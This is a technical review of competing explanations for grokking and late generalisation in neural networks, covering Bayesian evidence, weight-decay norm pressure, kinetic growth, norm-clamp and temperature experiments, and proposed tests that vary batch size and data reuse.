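The marginal likelihood of a model is the probability it assigns to all the data, averaged over its prior. It determines the model's posterior odds against another model with the same prior probability. By the chain rule of probability,

ln P(data) = Σ ln P(sample i | earlier samples).

The negative of each term is the loss on a new sample before the model learns from it, so the model with the smaller total of these losses has the higher marginal likelihood.

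For example, suppose a coin lands heads three times in a row. An exact Bayesian learner that starts by treating every bias as equally likely gives the first head a probability of 1/2, the second 2/3 and the third 3/4. The product is 1/4, which is also the average of p³ over all biases p from 0 to 1. A model that assumes the coin is fair gives the three heads a probability of 1/8. The data favour the first model by two to one because its predictions adapted to the heads it had already seen.

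*A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection* (Lyle, Schut and colleagues, 2020) uses this identity to connect learning speed with Bayesian model selection. The evidence is a running total, which matters for late switches. Suppose a generalising solution has a loss of 0.1 on every new sample, while a memorising solution has a loss of 2 on each of the first 1,000 samples and zero afterwards. The memorising solution has the lower current loss from sample 1,001, but its total remains higher until sample 20,000, so a Bayesian learner with equal prior odds switches only then. A kinetic switch depends on current gradients and could happen much earlier. Chan and colleagues' regret account also compares totals, so on this point it is closer to the Bayesian explanation than to the kinetic equations.

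An exact Bayesian learner ends with the same total whatever the order of the samples, but a network trained by gradient descent may not. One could therefore test the identity directly by training copies of one network on the same samples in different orders, using each sample once.

Repeated data break the identity because the sum has exactly one term per sample. In the modular-addition runs, the loss on later passes measures how well the network remembers pairs it has already seen, so the area under the whole training curve is not a marginal likelihood. The identity is more relevant to transient in-context learning, where the sequences are almost always new.

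Computing the total also requires averaging the predictions for each sample over the posterior given the earlier samples. If the experimenter draws only one set of weights from each posterior and adds up the losses, the resulting estimate of the log marginal likelihood is too low on average. The gap is larger when each new sample changes the posterior more. Averaging the predictions of several draws reduces it.

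Gradient descent can supply these draws exactly in linear models with noiseless targets and more weights than samples. If the experimenter draws the starting weights from the prior and trains to convergence, the final weights are a sample from the posterior. Lyle and colleagues extend this to infinitely wide networks with a modified training procedure. In both cases, the experimenter has to train to convergence on each successively larger subset of the data, so speed means the number of samples a model needs, not the number of training steps.

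Confusing convergence speed with marginal likelihood can reverse which model appears better supported. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) points out that a model that takes more steps to converge can still have the higher marginal likelihood if its first prediction is better. For example, losses of 3, 0, 0 and 0 add up to 3, while losses of 0.5 on all four samples add up to 2. The first model reaches zero loss sooner, but its higher total loss means it has the lower marginal likelihood.

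Lyle and colleagues conjecture that the connection extends to ordinary deep networks. They trained several small networks on images of clothing, and those with a lower sum of training losses tended to have a lower test loss. When they trained a weighted combination of networks, gradient descent gave more weight to those with lower test error. Parts within a single network showed a similar trend. These correlations fit the conjecture, but a fast-learning part could also gain weight because it reduces the loss early. The experiments do not separate that effect from Bayesian selection.

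### Noisy training as sampling from a posterior

Stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient from a batch of samples at a time, so its steps are noisy. With a constant learning rate, the weights keep moving around a minimum instead of settling at it. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, 2017) showed how to make this motion resemble sampling from a posterior.

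Take a single weight near a minimum where the loss has curvature h, and let g be the variance of its gradient across samples. Each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh and adds noise of variance η²g/B. For small η, the two effects balance when the variance of the weight is

ηg / (2hB).

The posterior there has a variance of 1/(nh), so the two match at

η = 2B/(ng).

With n = 10,000, B = 100 and g = 1, the required learning rate is 0.02. If the experimenter uses 0.1 instead, the variance is five times larger and matches a posterior based on only 2,000 samples.

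More generally, the random motion corresponds to 2B/(ηg) samples. This formula does not contain n, so adding distinct training samples while keeping η, B and g fixed does not narrow the motion. The effective temperature, or strength of the random motion, is roughly η/B. With momentum β, it is proportional to η/((1 − β)B).

With many weights, Mandt and colleagues replace g by its average over the weights, but a single learning rate then gives only the closest match to the posterior. An exact match requires rescaling the steps by the inverse of the noise covariance, the matrix that describes the noise in every direction. If the noise variance is proportional to curvature, with g = h, the variance of the motion is η/(2B) in every direction, whereas the posterior would spread further in flatter directions. Plain stochastic gradient descent can therefore lose the information about volume that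 the Bayesian explanation relies on.

Mandt and colleagues assume Gaussian noise with constant covariance, steps small enough to approximate continuous motion, and a loss that curves upwards in every direction around the minimum. The last condition excludes the flat surfaces of solutions for which the LLC is most useful. Their result also describes motion around one minimum, while a late switch involves two solutions. They note that the time to leave a minimum typically grows exponentially with the height of the barrier around it, so a network may sample well around one solution without visiting another in proportion to its posterior probability.

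The noise can also disappear if a network fits every sample exactly and has no penalty, because each sample's gradient is then zero. With an L2 penalty, the loss gradients have to balance the penalty's gradient, so some noise remains, as Wang and Jacot observe. Weight decay can therefore speed up a switch by maintaining the noise as well as by reducing the norm. Comparing full-batch with small-batch training at the same λ would help separate these effects.

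Wang and Jacot also give an example in which noise causes a late switch that is not posterior sampling. They trained deep linear networks to fill in missing entries of a matrix, drawing the visible entries at random with replacement. With more than two layers, the penalised loss can have local minima of different ranks. They proved that, for small enough λ and η, stochastic gradient descent can jump from a higher rank to a lower one but never back, whereas a posterior sampler would sometimes return to the higher rank.

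In one run, Wang and Jacot trained a three-layer network to complete a 2 × 2 matrix with a missing entry. With a learning rate of 0.2 and a penalty of 0.1 times the squared norm, the network's rank jumped down to one at around step 2,000. They copied the network at different times and continued training the copies with a smaller penalty and learning rate. Only the copies made after the jump recovered the missing entry, so the switch was towards a solution that generalises. The theory behind the switch requires both a penalty and noise. Its practical importance is uncertain, because the average wait for a jump can be extremely long and the proof relies on drawing the same few columns many times in a row.

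Chemical kinetics offers another way to combine the explanations. Kozyrev (2025), in *How to explain grokking*, treats grokking as random motion among weights with zero training loss and sets the rate of switching proportional to

exp(−(F₁ − F₀)/θ).

Here F₀ and F₁ are the free energies of the starting region and the region the network has to cross, and θ is the temperature. The formula is kinetic because it gives a rate and Bayesian because free energies determine that rate, so a good fit to it would not favour either explanation.

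Kozyrev also argues that if each extra training sample removes the same fraction of the zero-loss volume, the time to grok should fall exponentially with the number of samples, as Power and colleagues had found. This is a reasonable qualitative argument. A second argument, that random motion explains why grokking took about a million steps when memorising took a thousand, is weaker. Random motion covers a distance proportional to the square root of time, so it would take a thousand squared, or a million, steps only if the distances and typical step sizes were the same in both phases. If the random steps were a third as long as the memorising steps, the prediction would be nine million. Kozyrev reports no new experiments, and the model keeps the temperature constant even where the training loss is zero.

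### Which signatures separate the explanations

Because of these correspondences, an experimenter can learn little about the cause of a late switch from any one of five common signatures. The experimenter also needs to keep the architecture fixed when comparing complexity. Cullen and colleagues found that the final LLC rose in proportion to the network's width, although networks of every width eventually generalised. Comparing Λ between networks of different widths would therefore confuse the effect of the architecture with that of the switch.

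| Signature | Norm-pressure explanation | Bayesian explanation | Kinetic explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt change | Yes, when decay removes the large starting weights that supported the first solution | Yes, because small changes in log odds produce large changes in probability | Yes, because growth is slow at first and then accelerates |
| Longer delay at higher K | Only if K changes the norms of the solutions in the right direction | Yes, because more stored labels raise complexity, and the gain in fit may shrink | Yes, because more labels take longer to learn |
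| Faster switching with more decay | Yes, with a delay proportional to 1/(ηλ) in the simplest case | Possible, through a narrower prior or more noise around a fitted solution | Only with an added penalty that weakens the earlier solution |
| Falling norm | Required if the training loss stays equal | Possible, if the prior favours small weights or the simpler solution happens to have them | Possible as a side effect of decay, but the growth equations without decay make the norm rise |
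| Changing complexity | Yes, in either direction, since the lower-norm solution may be simpler or more complex | Yes, upwards in exchange for better fit or downwards at equal fit | Yes, usually upwards as the network adds patterns or stored labels |

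## Testing by changing the weight norm or the penalty

One way to test the norm-pressure explanation is to set λ to zero and check whether the network still switches. If it doesn't, the penalty may have caused the switch by favouring small weights, but the matching Gaussian prior favours them too. That prior has variance 1/(nλ), so removing the penalty also makes the prior flat. The result therefore cannot separate norm pressure from this version of the Bayesian explanation.

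Failing to see a switch after removing weight decay doesn't exclude the kinetic explanation either. Without decay the weights usually grow, so a step of a given size changes the network's behaviour less. The switch may come after the run has ended.

If the network still switches without an explicit penalty, this refutes only the claim that such a penalty is necessary. If the norm also rises, as it did in *When Data Falls Short* and in a similar case that *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) cites, a falling norm cannot have caused the switch.

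A few runs can also give the wrong answer by chance. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a network of about 12,000 weights generalised on addition modulo 10 in 20% of runs without weight decay, 27% with λ = 0.01, 90% with λ = 0.1 and none with λ = 1. If the true rate is 20%, five runs will all fail about a third of the time. The five failures without weight decay in *Grokking Can Be Steered* are statistically compatible with any true generalisation rate up to about 45%.

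*Grokking Can Be Steered* also estimates the weight norm along directions that do not affect the training outputs. At epoch 300, every run that later grokked had a lower value than every run without decay, as the norm-pressure explanation predicts. But the runs with λ = 0.0001 grokked with a value of 31.3, higher than in some configurations that only memorised, so no single threshold on this norm predicted the outcome.

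### Changing weight decay for a short time

Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, briefly raised or lowered λ at many points on the plateau between fitting the training data and generalising, then restored it. Each run continued from a saved copy of the weights and the optimiser's state, so runs from the same point differed only in the temporary change to λ. The tasks were modular addition, sparse parity and deciding whether two integers are both odd or both even.

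The simplest norm-pressure law predicts that, if the weights shrink freely, the switch comes when the accumulated decay reaches a fixed total. Raising λ by Δλ for τ epochs should therefore bring the switch forward by τΔλ/λ epochs, regardless of when the increase occurs. For example, doubling λ for 100 epochs should bring it forward by 100 epochs.

In one run on the integer task, the network fitted its training data by epoch 375 and reached 95% test accuracy at about epoch 9,625. Brief changes to weight decay before epoch 5,000 shifted the switching time, but not consistently with the size or direction of the change. Starting at about epoch 5,000 to 5,500, stronger decay brought the switch forward and weaker decay delayed it, and larger changes had larger effects. Test accuracy was still at chance when this pattern appeared.

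Across 30 runs on this task, the total norm stayed within about 4% of its value at the time of fitting, so the time it takes to shrink cannot explain the delay. Lin and Wang favour the explanation that the network drifts slowly along the solutions that fit the data. This is possible if a small fall in the norm accompanies a large change in the function it computes, but it does not explain the disordered early responses.

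They also checked whether a pulse changed which solution the network reached. They measured the test loss along a straight line between the weights of the pulsed and unpulsed networks, each taken when it first reached the same test accuracy. The loss often rose along this line after early pulses but hardly rose after late ones, even though late pulses still changed the switching time. The penalty can therefore affect timing after the network's eventual solution is largely determined. Short changes to an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, gave a similar pattern of timing.

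### Holding the norm fixed

A norm clamp rescales the weights after every step to keep their total size fixed. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) used one on a two-layer network learning addition modulo 59 from 40% of the pairs. They trained it with full-batch AdamW, using λ = 1 and η = 0.001 by default. The clamped and unclamped runs used matched random seeds, so they had the same starting weights, data split and training up to the intervention.

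Without a clamp, the norm rose during memorisation, peaked near step 340 and then fell. Test accuracy passed 90% when the norm was close to 55. The norm at this point stayed between 54.8 and 56.4 as the share of pairs used for training went from 30% to 65%. With λ = 3, it stayed close to 49 over a tenfold range of learning rates, although the switching time changed sevenfold. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reports a similar but looser pattern, in which the typical weight size at the switch varied by 14.5% across five networks.

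The network might need to reach this norm before it can switch, or it might only happen to have this norm when it switches. To find out which, Truong and colleagues held the norm at ρ times its value at the switch in unclamped runs. They ran 16 seeds for up to 30,000 steps in each condition. The median switching times, in steps, were:

| ρ | Held norm | η = 0.001 | η = 0.002 | η = 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
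| 0.85 | 46.4 | 1,492 | 916 | 587 |
| 1.00 | 54.6 | 4,077 | 2,891 | 1,256 |
| 1.15 | 62.8 | 13,426 | 12,317 | 8,007 |
| 1.30 | 71.0 | 27,925 | 23,168 | 16,893 |

The networks switched at every held norm, so switching doesn't require a particular norm. However, a larger norm greatly delayed the switch. With η = 0.001 and ρ = 1.30, an experimenter who stopped after 20,000 steps would have seen no switch and might have concluded that a high norm prevents it.

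Truong and colleagues fitted a switching time proportional to exp(7.4ρ) for ρ from 0.85 to 1.15. Over that range the fit predicts a 9.2-fold increase, close to the measured 9.0. The headline nineteenfold increase is for the wider range from 0.85 to 1.30. The measured ratio there is 18.7, but the same exponent gives 28, so the exponential law does not describe the whole range.

The time limit could explain at most part of this shortfall. A few of the runs at ρ = 1.30 had not switched by step 30,000, but in a repeat with a limit of 160,000 steps, every run switched and the typical delay was still only about 0.7 times the extrapolated value. A finer sweep at ten levels gave an exponent of 7.64, and the exponential held as far as ρ = 1.25. At other moduli, the exponent ranged from 7.9 at modulus 41 to 7.1 at modulus 71. At modulus 31, the clamp at ρ = 0.85 prevented generalisation within the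 time limit, perhaps because the network could not express the solution with so small a norm.

The clamp also cancels weight decay, except that it makes each step 0.1% larger when η = 0.001 and λ = 1. These networks therefore switched with almost no pressure from decay and no fall in the norm after the clamp began.

Circuit efficiency could still explain the direction of the switch. At a fixed norm, a more efficient circuit produces larger logits, which lowers the usual classification loss a little further. The norm-pressure explanation would then explain why the generalising solution wins, while the residual loss would drive the switch and affect its speed, as in the kinetic explanation.

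The clamp at ρ = 1 caused almost no delay, which suggests that rescaling the weights at every step does not itself cause much delay. Truong and colleagues also rescaled the weights once and then let training continue without the clamp. The median switching time varied by a factor of only 1.2 as ρ went from 0.70 to 1.30, whereas under a sustained clamp it varied by a factor of 7.3 between 0.90 and 1.15.

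This null result is consistent with norm pressure. Under the logarithmic delay law, weight decay needs about ln(1.30/0.70)/(ηλ), or 620, extra steps to remove the difference between the largest and smallest rescaling. That is only about 15% of a 4,000-step switching time, so the law predicts roughly the small effect observed.

Truong and colleagues also argue that no setting of weight decay reaches the slow, high-norm states that the clamp creates. But they compared the clamp with free runs at λ = 1 or more. Their networks with λ = 0.3 switched at a norm of about 63, the same norm as at ρ = 1.15. On sparse parity, they found that weaker decay had the same effect as the high-norm clamp. To show that modular addition is different, they would need to compare switching times at lower values of λ.

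### When the norm sets the size of the outputs

Layer normalisation (LayerNorm) rescales a layer's activations to a standard size, so multiplying the weights before it by a constant has almost no effect on the outputs. In a one-layer attention network with LayerNorm, Truong and colleagues found that the total norm at the switch varied by 15% to 17% with the share of training data. Only the norm of the last weight matrix, which comes after the final LayerNorm and sets the size of the logits, stayed nearly constant. Clamping one group of weights at a time delayed the switch by at most a factor of two.

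Removing LayerNorm restored the strong effect. The median switching time rose from 718 steps at ρ = 0.85 to 73,966 at ρ = 1.15, with a fitted exponent of 15.5. The total norm thus had a large effect only where it controlled the size of the outputs.

The clamp changes the norm and the size of the logits together. Truong (2026), in *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, separated them by dividing the logits by a fixed number, called a temperature, before calculating the loss. The temperature is not a weight, so it changes the logits without changing the norm.

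At modulus 59, raising the held norm by 15% increased the switching time from 3,675 to 12,600 steps. Choosing a temperature that brought the logits back to their baseline size removed 83% of this delay, and 89% of the corresponding delay at modulus 97. The temperature hardly changed the time to memorise, so it did not simply speed up all learning.

Even with matched logits, the higher-norm networks would still switch about 41% later than the baseline at modulus 59 and 26% later at modulus 97. The logits were also matched at the time of the switch, so their size partly resulted from the training it is meant to explain. The strongest evidence is therefore that changing the temperature at a fixed norm changed the delay.

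With squared error, the target values fix the size of the outputs, and the temperature could hardly change it. Under this loss, the same 15% increase in the norm lengthened the switching time by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9, compared with 3.4 under the classification loss. A result about the norm under one loss may not hold under the other.

Truong attributes the main effect to saturation, where large logits make the network's predictions so confident that little loss is left to drive learning. This fits the kinetic explanation, but the Adam optimiser rescales its steps, so a uniformly smaller gradient should not slow learning much until the gradient approaches the small constant in Adam's divisor. A full explanation would have to show which part of the gradient shrinks under saturation.

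Factors other than the norm can also change when the switch happens. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, mixed 10% of another example's internal representation into each example during training, which delayed the switch by about 5,000 steps. When they also rescaled the weights to follow the norm of the unmixed runs, the delay was about 8,300 steps in the 28 of 30 runs that switched. They conclude that the network has to concentrate its representations in fewer directions before it can generalise. But mixing also makes the task harder to fit, so the experiment is clearer evidence that the norm does not determine the timing than it is for their explanation.

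### Effective learning rate

Changing the norm also changes how far each training step moves the function. If multiplying all the weights by a constant leaves the outputs the same, this distance depends on the size of the step relative to the weights. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, therefore use an effective learning rate of η/‖w‖² for gradient descent and η/‖w‖ for Adam, where η is the learning rate and ‖w‖ is the weight norm. Doubling the weights divides the effective rate by four under gradient descent and by two under Adam.

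In this kinetic account, weight decay speeds up the switch by keeping the weights small enough for training steps to change the network's features. To test this, Lyle and colleagues trained a transformer with one attention layer on 20% of the pairs in addition modulo 117. They let the norm change in some runs and periodically rescaled the weights to their original norm in others. Without LayerNorm, the rescaled networks generalised quickly and consistently. The networks with a free norm needed strong weight decay to do the same.

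This is good evidence that the norm does not have to fall below its starting value. It does not isolate the effective learning rate, because keeping the weights at their original norm also limits the size of the logits. The clamp experiment allows a more direct comparison. With ρ = 1.30 and η = 0.002, the effective learning rate under Adam is 31% higher than with ρ = 0.85 and η = 0.001, yet the median switching time is 23,168 steps rather than 1,492. The effective learning rate cannot be the main cause of that difference, although the comparison is only approximate for a network whose outputs depend on the norm.

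Lyle and colleagues found that their rescaled networks did not generalise with LayerNorm, even at a high effective learning rate. They suggest that LayerNorm made the inputs to attention so large that attention became too sharply focused to train well. Applying weight decay to LayerNorm's scale parameters restored generalisation. Fast feature change is therefore not enough to make a network generalise.

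They could also trigger the switch late in training by raising the learning rate. They trained networks for up to several hundred thousand steps at a rate too low for grokking, then raised it while keeping the weight norm under control. Raising it to 0.01 changed the features and led to generalisation, but raising it to 0.001 did not. This supports a kinetic account of the timing. However, the decay on the scale parameters was still active, so the experiment does not show that the higher learning rate would have worked without any penalty.

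### Penalties on other quantities

Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, replaced the L2 penalty with others, including the L1 penalty, which favours weights that are exactly zero, and the nuclear norm (the sum of a matrix's singular values), which favours low rank. A network learning addition modulo 97 grokked with either penalty, and a smaller learning rate or weaker penalty lengthened the delay before it generalised. With the L1 penalty, the L2 norm rose as the network generalised.

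Their theorem extends the 1/(ηλ) delay from weight decay to a broad class of penalties of strength λ. Grokking occurs if the fitting solution with the lowest penalty generalises. A delay proportional to 1/(ηλ) therefore does not show that the L2 norm is the relevant quantity.

In an example with a known answer, the choice of penalty affected whether the model found it. Notsawo and colleagues tried to recover 100 numbers, only five of them nonzero, from 30 measurements. With a weak L1 penalty, the model first fitted the measurements and recovered the right numbers much later. With an L2 penalty, it also fitted the measurements, but the solution with the lowest L2 norm spread small values over many of the numbers and was wrong. When training started from large weights, the L2 penalty produced a late, sudden change in the test error, but the model still didn't reach the right answer.

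These results contradict the claim that grokking always follows a fall in the L2 norm, but pressure on another quantity could still cause the switch. They do not favour this broader norm-pressure explanation over the Bayesian one, because an L1 penalty corresponds to a Laplace prior, which is sharply peaked at zero. The norm-pressure explanation stays testable if the experimenter first measures the penalised quantity in both solutions. A penalty should speed up the switch only if that quantity is lower in the later solution. The best test would use a penalty that is higher for the later solution, because the norm-pressure explanation then predicts a delay.

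Small starting weights can replace an explicit penalty for sparsity, as they can for low rank in linear networks. When Notsawo and colleagues represented each unknown number as a product of two or more weights, gradient descent from small starting weights found the sparse answer. Training with every explicit penalty set to zero may therefore still favor certain solutions because of the architecture and the starting weights.

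### Penalties and transient in-context learning

In the Omniglot experiments, where in-context learning faded without a penalty, Singh and colleagues tried an L2 penalty on nearly all the weights. As they raised its strength towards 0.0001, in-context learning faded more slowly and eventually did not fade during the runs. With some penalties, recall from the weights rose and then declined.

With a penalty above 0.0001, in-context learning faded again, but accuracy on the in-weights evaluator stayed at zero, so this was probably not a faster version of the original switch. The penalty may have been too strong for the network to keep either solution, although the in-weights evaluator would not detect a hybrid solution that works only when the correct label appears somewhere in the context. Each condition had only two random starts.

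The effect also depended on which weights the penalty covered. When Singh and colleagues applied weight decay only to the attention layers, in-context learning still faded. Applying it only to the feed-forward layers, or only to the network that encodes the images, made in-context learning last longer. They relate this to earlier evidence that transformers store learned facts mainly in feed-forward layers.

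Suppose the in-context solution has a squared norm of 60 in the attention layers and 40 elsewhere, while the memorising solution has 20 and 120. A penalty on all the weights favours the in-context solution, whose total is 100 rather than 140. A penalty on the attention layers alone favours the memorising solution, whose squared norm there is 20 rather than 60. This could explain why decay on the attention layer sped up fading in Nguyen and Reddy's minimal model, while a penalty on almost all the weights slowed it in the Omniglot network.

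Singh and colleagues inferred which solution has the higher norm from the effect of the broad penalty, without measuring either norm. Under the kinetic explanation, the same effect could arise because a penalty on the feed-forward layers slows the growth of recall.

### Changing the norm without changing the function

A better test would change the norm while leaving every output the same. This is possible in a network with ReLU units, which pass positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. The experimenter multiplies a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number c and divides its outgoing weights by c. If two layers each have a squared norm of 50, doing this to every hidden unit with c = 2 raises their total from 100 to 212.5. In a standard attention layer, multiplying the query weights by c and dividing the key weights by c leaves the attention pattern unchanged.

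The two copies would still learn at different speeds. Multiplying a weight by c divides its gradient by c, so gradient descent needs a learning rate c² times as large to make the equivalent step, while Adam needs a rate c times as large. With c = 2 under gradient descent, the first layer needs a learning rate of 4η and the second needs η/4. With momentum or Adam, the experimenter also has to rescale the optimiser's stored averages.

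Without a penalty, the two copies should then give the same outputs at every step, apart from rounding and Adam's small constant. All three explanations predict the same switching time for both copies, so a difference would suggest an error in the set-up. Adding the same L2 penalty to both copies is more informative. In the gradient-descent example, the penalty shrinks the first layer of the rescaled copy by a fraction 4ηλ per step and the second by ηλ/4. This initially shrinks the outputs about twice as fast as in the original, so the norm-pressure explanation predicts a different switching time.

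*The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) also predicts that the weights will follow the direction of steepest decrease in the norm at zero training loss. The experimenter can calculate this direction and compare it with the actual change in each copy.

A second experiment would raise η and lower λ while keeping ηλ constant. The drift towards lower norm then takes the same number of steps, but learning from the residual loss speeds up. The table gives the predictions for each experiment.

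| Change | Norm-pressure explanation | Bayesian explanation | Kinetic explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set λ to zero | The switch disappears, unless gradient descent itself favours low norm | A preference from a Gaussian prior disappears; one from the volume of good weights remains | The switch remains, but may come later as the weights grow |
| Hold the total norm fixed | The switch cannot come from a falling norm, but an efficient solution can still win by lowering the loss | The posterior favours whichever solution is more probable at that norm, but gives no switching time | The switch remains while there is residual loss, and comes later if larger outputs reduce that loss |
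| Rescale the layers, match the effective learning rate and keep the same L2 penalty | The switching time changes | The odds stay the same, because both copies belong to the same solution | The switching time stays the same, unless the penalty weakens the earlier solution |
| Raise η with ηλ constant | The switching time stays the same | The prior becomes wider, so the preference for small weights weakens | The switch comes earlier, roughly in proportion to 1/η |

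The third row separates norm pressure from a Bayesian preference based on volume, but not from a Bayesian account based only on the most probable setting of the weights.

Truong's temperature experiment is close to this test, but it matched only the average size of the logits, not the outputs themselves. It also kept η the same when the norm rose by 15%, which lowered the effective learning rate by about 13%. If the switching time is inversely proportional to that rate, the lower rate accounts for a 15% longer delay, which is part of the 41% and 26% increases that remained after matching the logits.

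## Testing by changing batch size, data reuse and starting point

In runs that draw fresh data at every step, t steps use Bt samples, where B is the batch size, so changing B separates the number of samples from the number of steps. The predictions for doubling B are derived from each explanation's equations, not from experiments.

### Doubling the batch at a fixed learning rate

If evidence comes from fresh samples, as in the Bayesian explanation, the switch should happen after a fixed number of them, so doubling the batch size should roughly halve the number of steps before the switch. In the free-energy example with an LLC gap of 20 and a loss gap of 0.01, the odds became even at about 19,800 samples. Training would reach that number in 198 steps with B = 100 and in 99 steps with B = 200.

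Norm pressure and kinetic growth both predict that, with the same η, a larger batch leaves the switching time in steps unchanged. The gradient is an average over the batch, so a larger batch makes it more accurate but not larger, and the weights follow nearly the same path. Changing the batch size can therefore distinguish both explanations from one in which the switch depends on the number of samples seen, but not from each other. The exception is a kinetic account that depends on how often the network has seen each item, such as the table of labels in the regret account, which also predicts that doubling the batch halves the switching time in steps.

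The Bayesian prediction is hard to meet because training averages the gradient over the batch. A posterior sums the log-likelihoods of the samples, so 200 samples provide twice as much evidence as 100. But a gradient step on 200 samples moves the weights no further, on average, than a step on 100.

Noise in the gradient matters if the earlier solution is a local minimum that the network can leave only by crossing a barrier in the loss. The Arrhenius law, a formula from chemistry for the rate of such crossings, gives

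t = t₀ exp(cB/η),

where t₀ is the typical time between attempts and c is proportional to the height of the barrier. The exponent contains B/η because the effective temperature is roughly η/B. Doubling B doubles the exponent, which squares the ratio t/t₀. If t₀ is 10 steps and the switch takes 1,000, doubling the batch lengthens it to 100,000.

| What sets the switching time | Steps after doubling B | Samples used | Fitted constants that could hide the difference |
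|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence from fresh samples | Half as many | The same | γ, which converts training time into evidence |
| Drift or growth along the average gradient | The same | Twice as many | Any growth rate refitted at each B |
| Escape over a barrier | t/t₀ times as many | 2t/t₀ times as many | t₀ and c |

In Wurgaft and colleagues' equation, evidence grows as γt^(1−α). For runs at a single batch size, measuring t in samples instead of steps only changes γ. If the experimenter refits γ at every batch size, the equation can fit a switching time that halves with each doubling of B or one that stays the same. With α = 0.5, halving requires multiplying γ by √2 per doubling, while a constant switching time requires no change in γ. The Arrhenius law is also hard to test with only two batch sizes, because its two constants can fit any increase between them. If the law holds across batch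 sizes B, 2B and 4B, the logarithm of the switching time should rise twice as much from 2B to 4B as from B to 2B.

Many experimenters raise the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, which would prevent this test from distinguishing the processes in the table. Doubling the two together would halve the number of steps needed for drift. It would leave the Arrhenius exponent unchanged but also halve t₀, because each unit of training time would take half as many steps. Every process in the table would therefore be expected to take half as many steps.

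For Adam with an L2 penalty in the loss, the predicted drift time can depend on the batch size B. *A Stochastic-Geometric Theory of Scaling Laws in Grokking* (Luo, Gagné and colleagues, 2026) derives a switching time for this case. Its main term is the logarithmic delay law multiplied by the typical gradient size, by which Adam divides each step. When batch noise dominates the gradient, this size is proportional to 1/√B, so doubling the batch shortens the delay by about 29%. A hundredfold change in B would change the main term tenfold, although Luo and colleagues call the dependence weak. AdamW does not divide its decay by the gradient size, so its drift should take the same number of steps at any B.

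They trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 127 and on combining permutations of five objects, with ten runs at each setting. They report that the switching times follow their law, but they fitted the law's constants to each task. The derivation also assumes a small η and a large B, which excludes the noisy conditions where escape over a barrier would be fastest.

*Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022) reports that, in a toy addition task with 45 training examples, networks generalised late with small batches and promptly with large ones when the part of the network that produces the answer had a low learning rate. This is evidence against the idea that networks need noise to escape over a barrier, because small batches make gradients noisier and so should lead to earlier generalisation.

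To test a kinetic explanation, the experimenter should also measure how fast each solution grows at each batch size. Song and Ye (2026) provide a way to do this in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*. They compared how long transformers took to memorise random labels with how long they took to generalise on modular division. A consistent delay in generalisation first appeared near the network size at which memorising became faster than generalising. Smaller networks generalised immediately, even when they had enough capacity to memorise the data. The time to memorise was about 12.1 exp(11.1f) epochs, where f is the fraction of the network's capacity that the labels fill. Song and Ye note that both times depend on the training settings, so these constants should not be used at another batch size.

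### Reusing a fixed dataset

Training repeatedly on a fixed dataset also separates samples from steps. After the first pass, t keeps growing but n does not, so the posterior given those n samples stays the same however long training lasts.

Suppose the network in the free-energy example trains on a pool of 10,000 samples with B = 100. It uses every sample once in the first 100 steps and ten times by step 1,000. Repeated samples add no evidence, so the log odds stay at −84 after step 100 and an exact Bayesian learner would never switch. With fresh samples, the same learner would switch at step 198. Drift and kinetic growth predict about the same switching time in both runs, as long as repeated samples give roughly the same gradients as fresh ones.

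A looser Bayesian account could treat each repeat as new evidence. Ten passes would then count as 100,000 samples, and the log odds would be about 770 in favour of the later solution. This version predicts the same switching time with or without reuse, so the test cannot distinguish it from drift. The experimenter therefore has to decide before the run whether repeats count as new evidence.

The pool must also be large enough, because with a small pool a network in the Omniglot task could memorise the answers to whole sequences instead of the labels of characters. This third solution would remove the residual loss that drives the other two. A gap between the loss on the pool and the loss on new sequences of the same kind would reveal this memorisation.

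Grokking experiments reuse their data, so it matters whether results are reported in steps or epochs. With 4,000 training pairs, an epoch takes 40 steps at a batch size of 100 and 20 steps at a batch size of 200. If the switch happens at step 10,000 in both cases, it moves from epoch 250 to epoch 500. A reader who sees only the epochs might conclude that the larger batch delayed the switch.

### Escape from a deliberate trap

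Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, tested escape by noise in linear networks with three layers of weights. For a pattern of strength q, of which the network has learned an amount u, the penalised loss is

(u − q)²/2 + (3λ/2)u^(2/3).

Near u = 0, the penalty rises faster than the loss falls. A network that has not learned the pattern is therefore in a local minimum, and small downhill steps cannot move it out of that minimum.

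The data contained two patterns, with strengths of 0.9 and 0.8. To start networks in a one-pattern solution, Ersoy and Wiesner first trained them with a penalty strong enough to suppress the weaker pattern. They then lowered the penalty strength λ to 0.32 and continued training with learning rate η = 0.08 and batch size B = 64. The networks kept the one-pattern solution for about 5,500 epochs before abruptly learning the second pattern. Networks that started with neither pattern took more than 10,000 epochs to learn both, while networks with ordinary random starting weights took about 10 epochs.

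They then measured the time to escape the one-pattern solution at five learning rates between 0.0005 and 0.005, with 50 runs at each. The logarithm of this time was nearly linear in B/η (R² = 0.991), as the Arrhenius law predicts.

However, B was 64 in every run. Drift takes a time proportional to 1/η, so it would produce a tenfold change over this range without any barrier. *Grokking in Linear Estimators* (2023) derives a delay proportional to 1/η in a linear model whose loss has no barriers. A pure 1/η law, plotted the same way at these five learning rates, gives an R² of 0.91. The observed fit is better, but having only five points makes it hard to tell the two laws apart. Even a real barrier crossing would include the tenfold change, because t₀ is proportional to 1/η.

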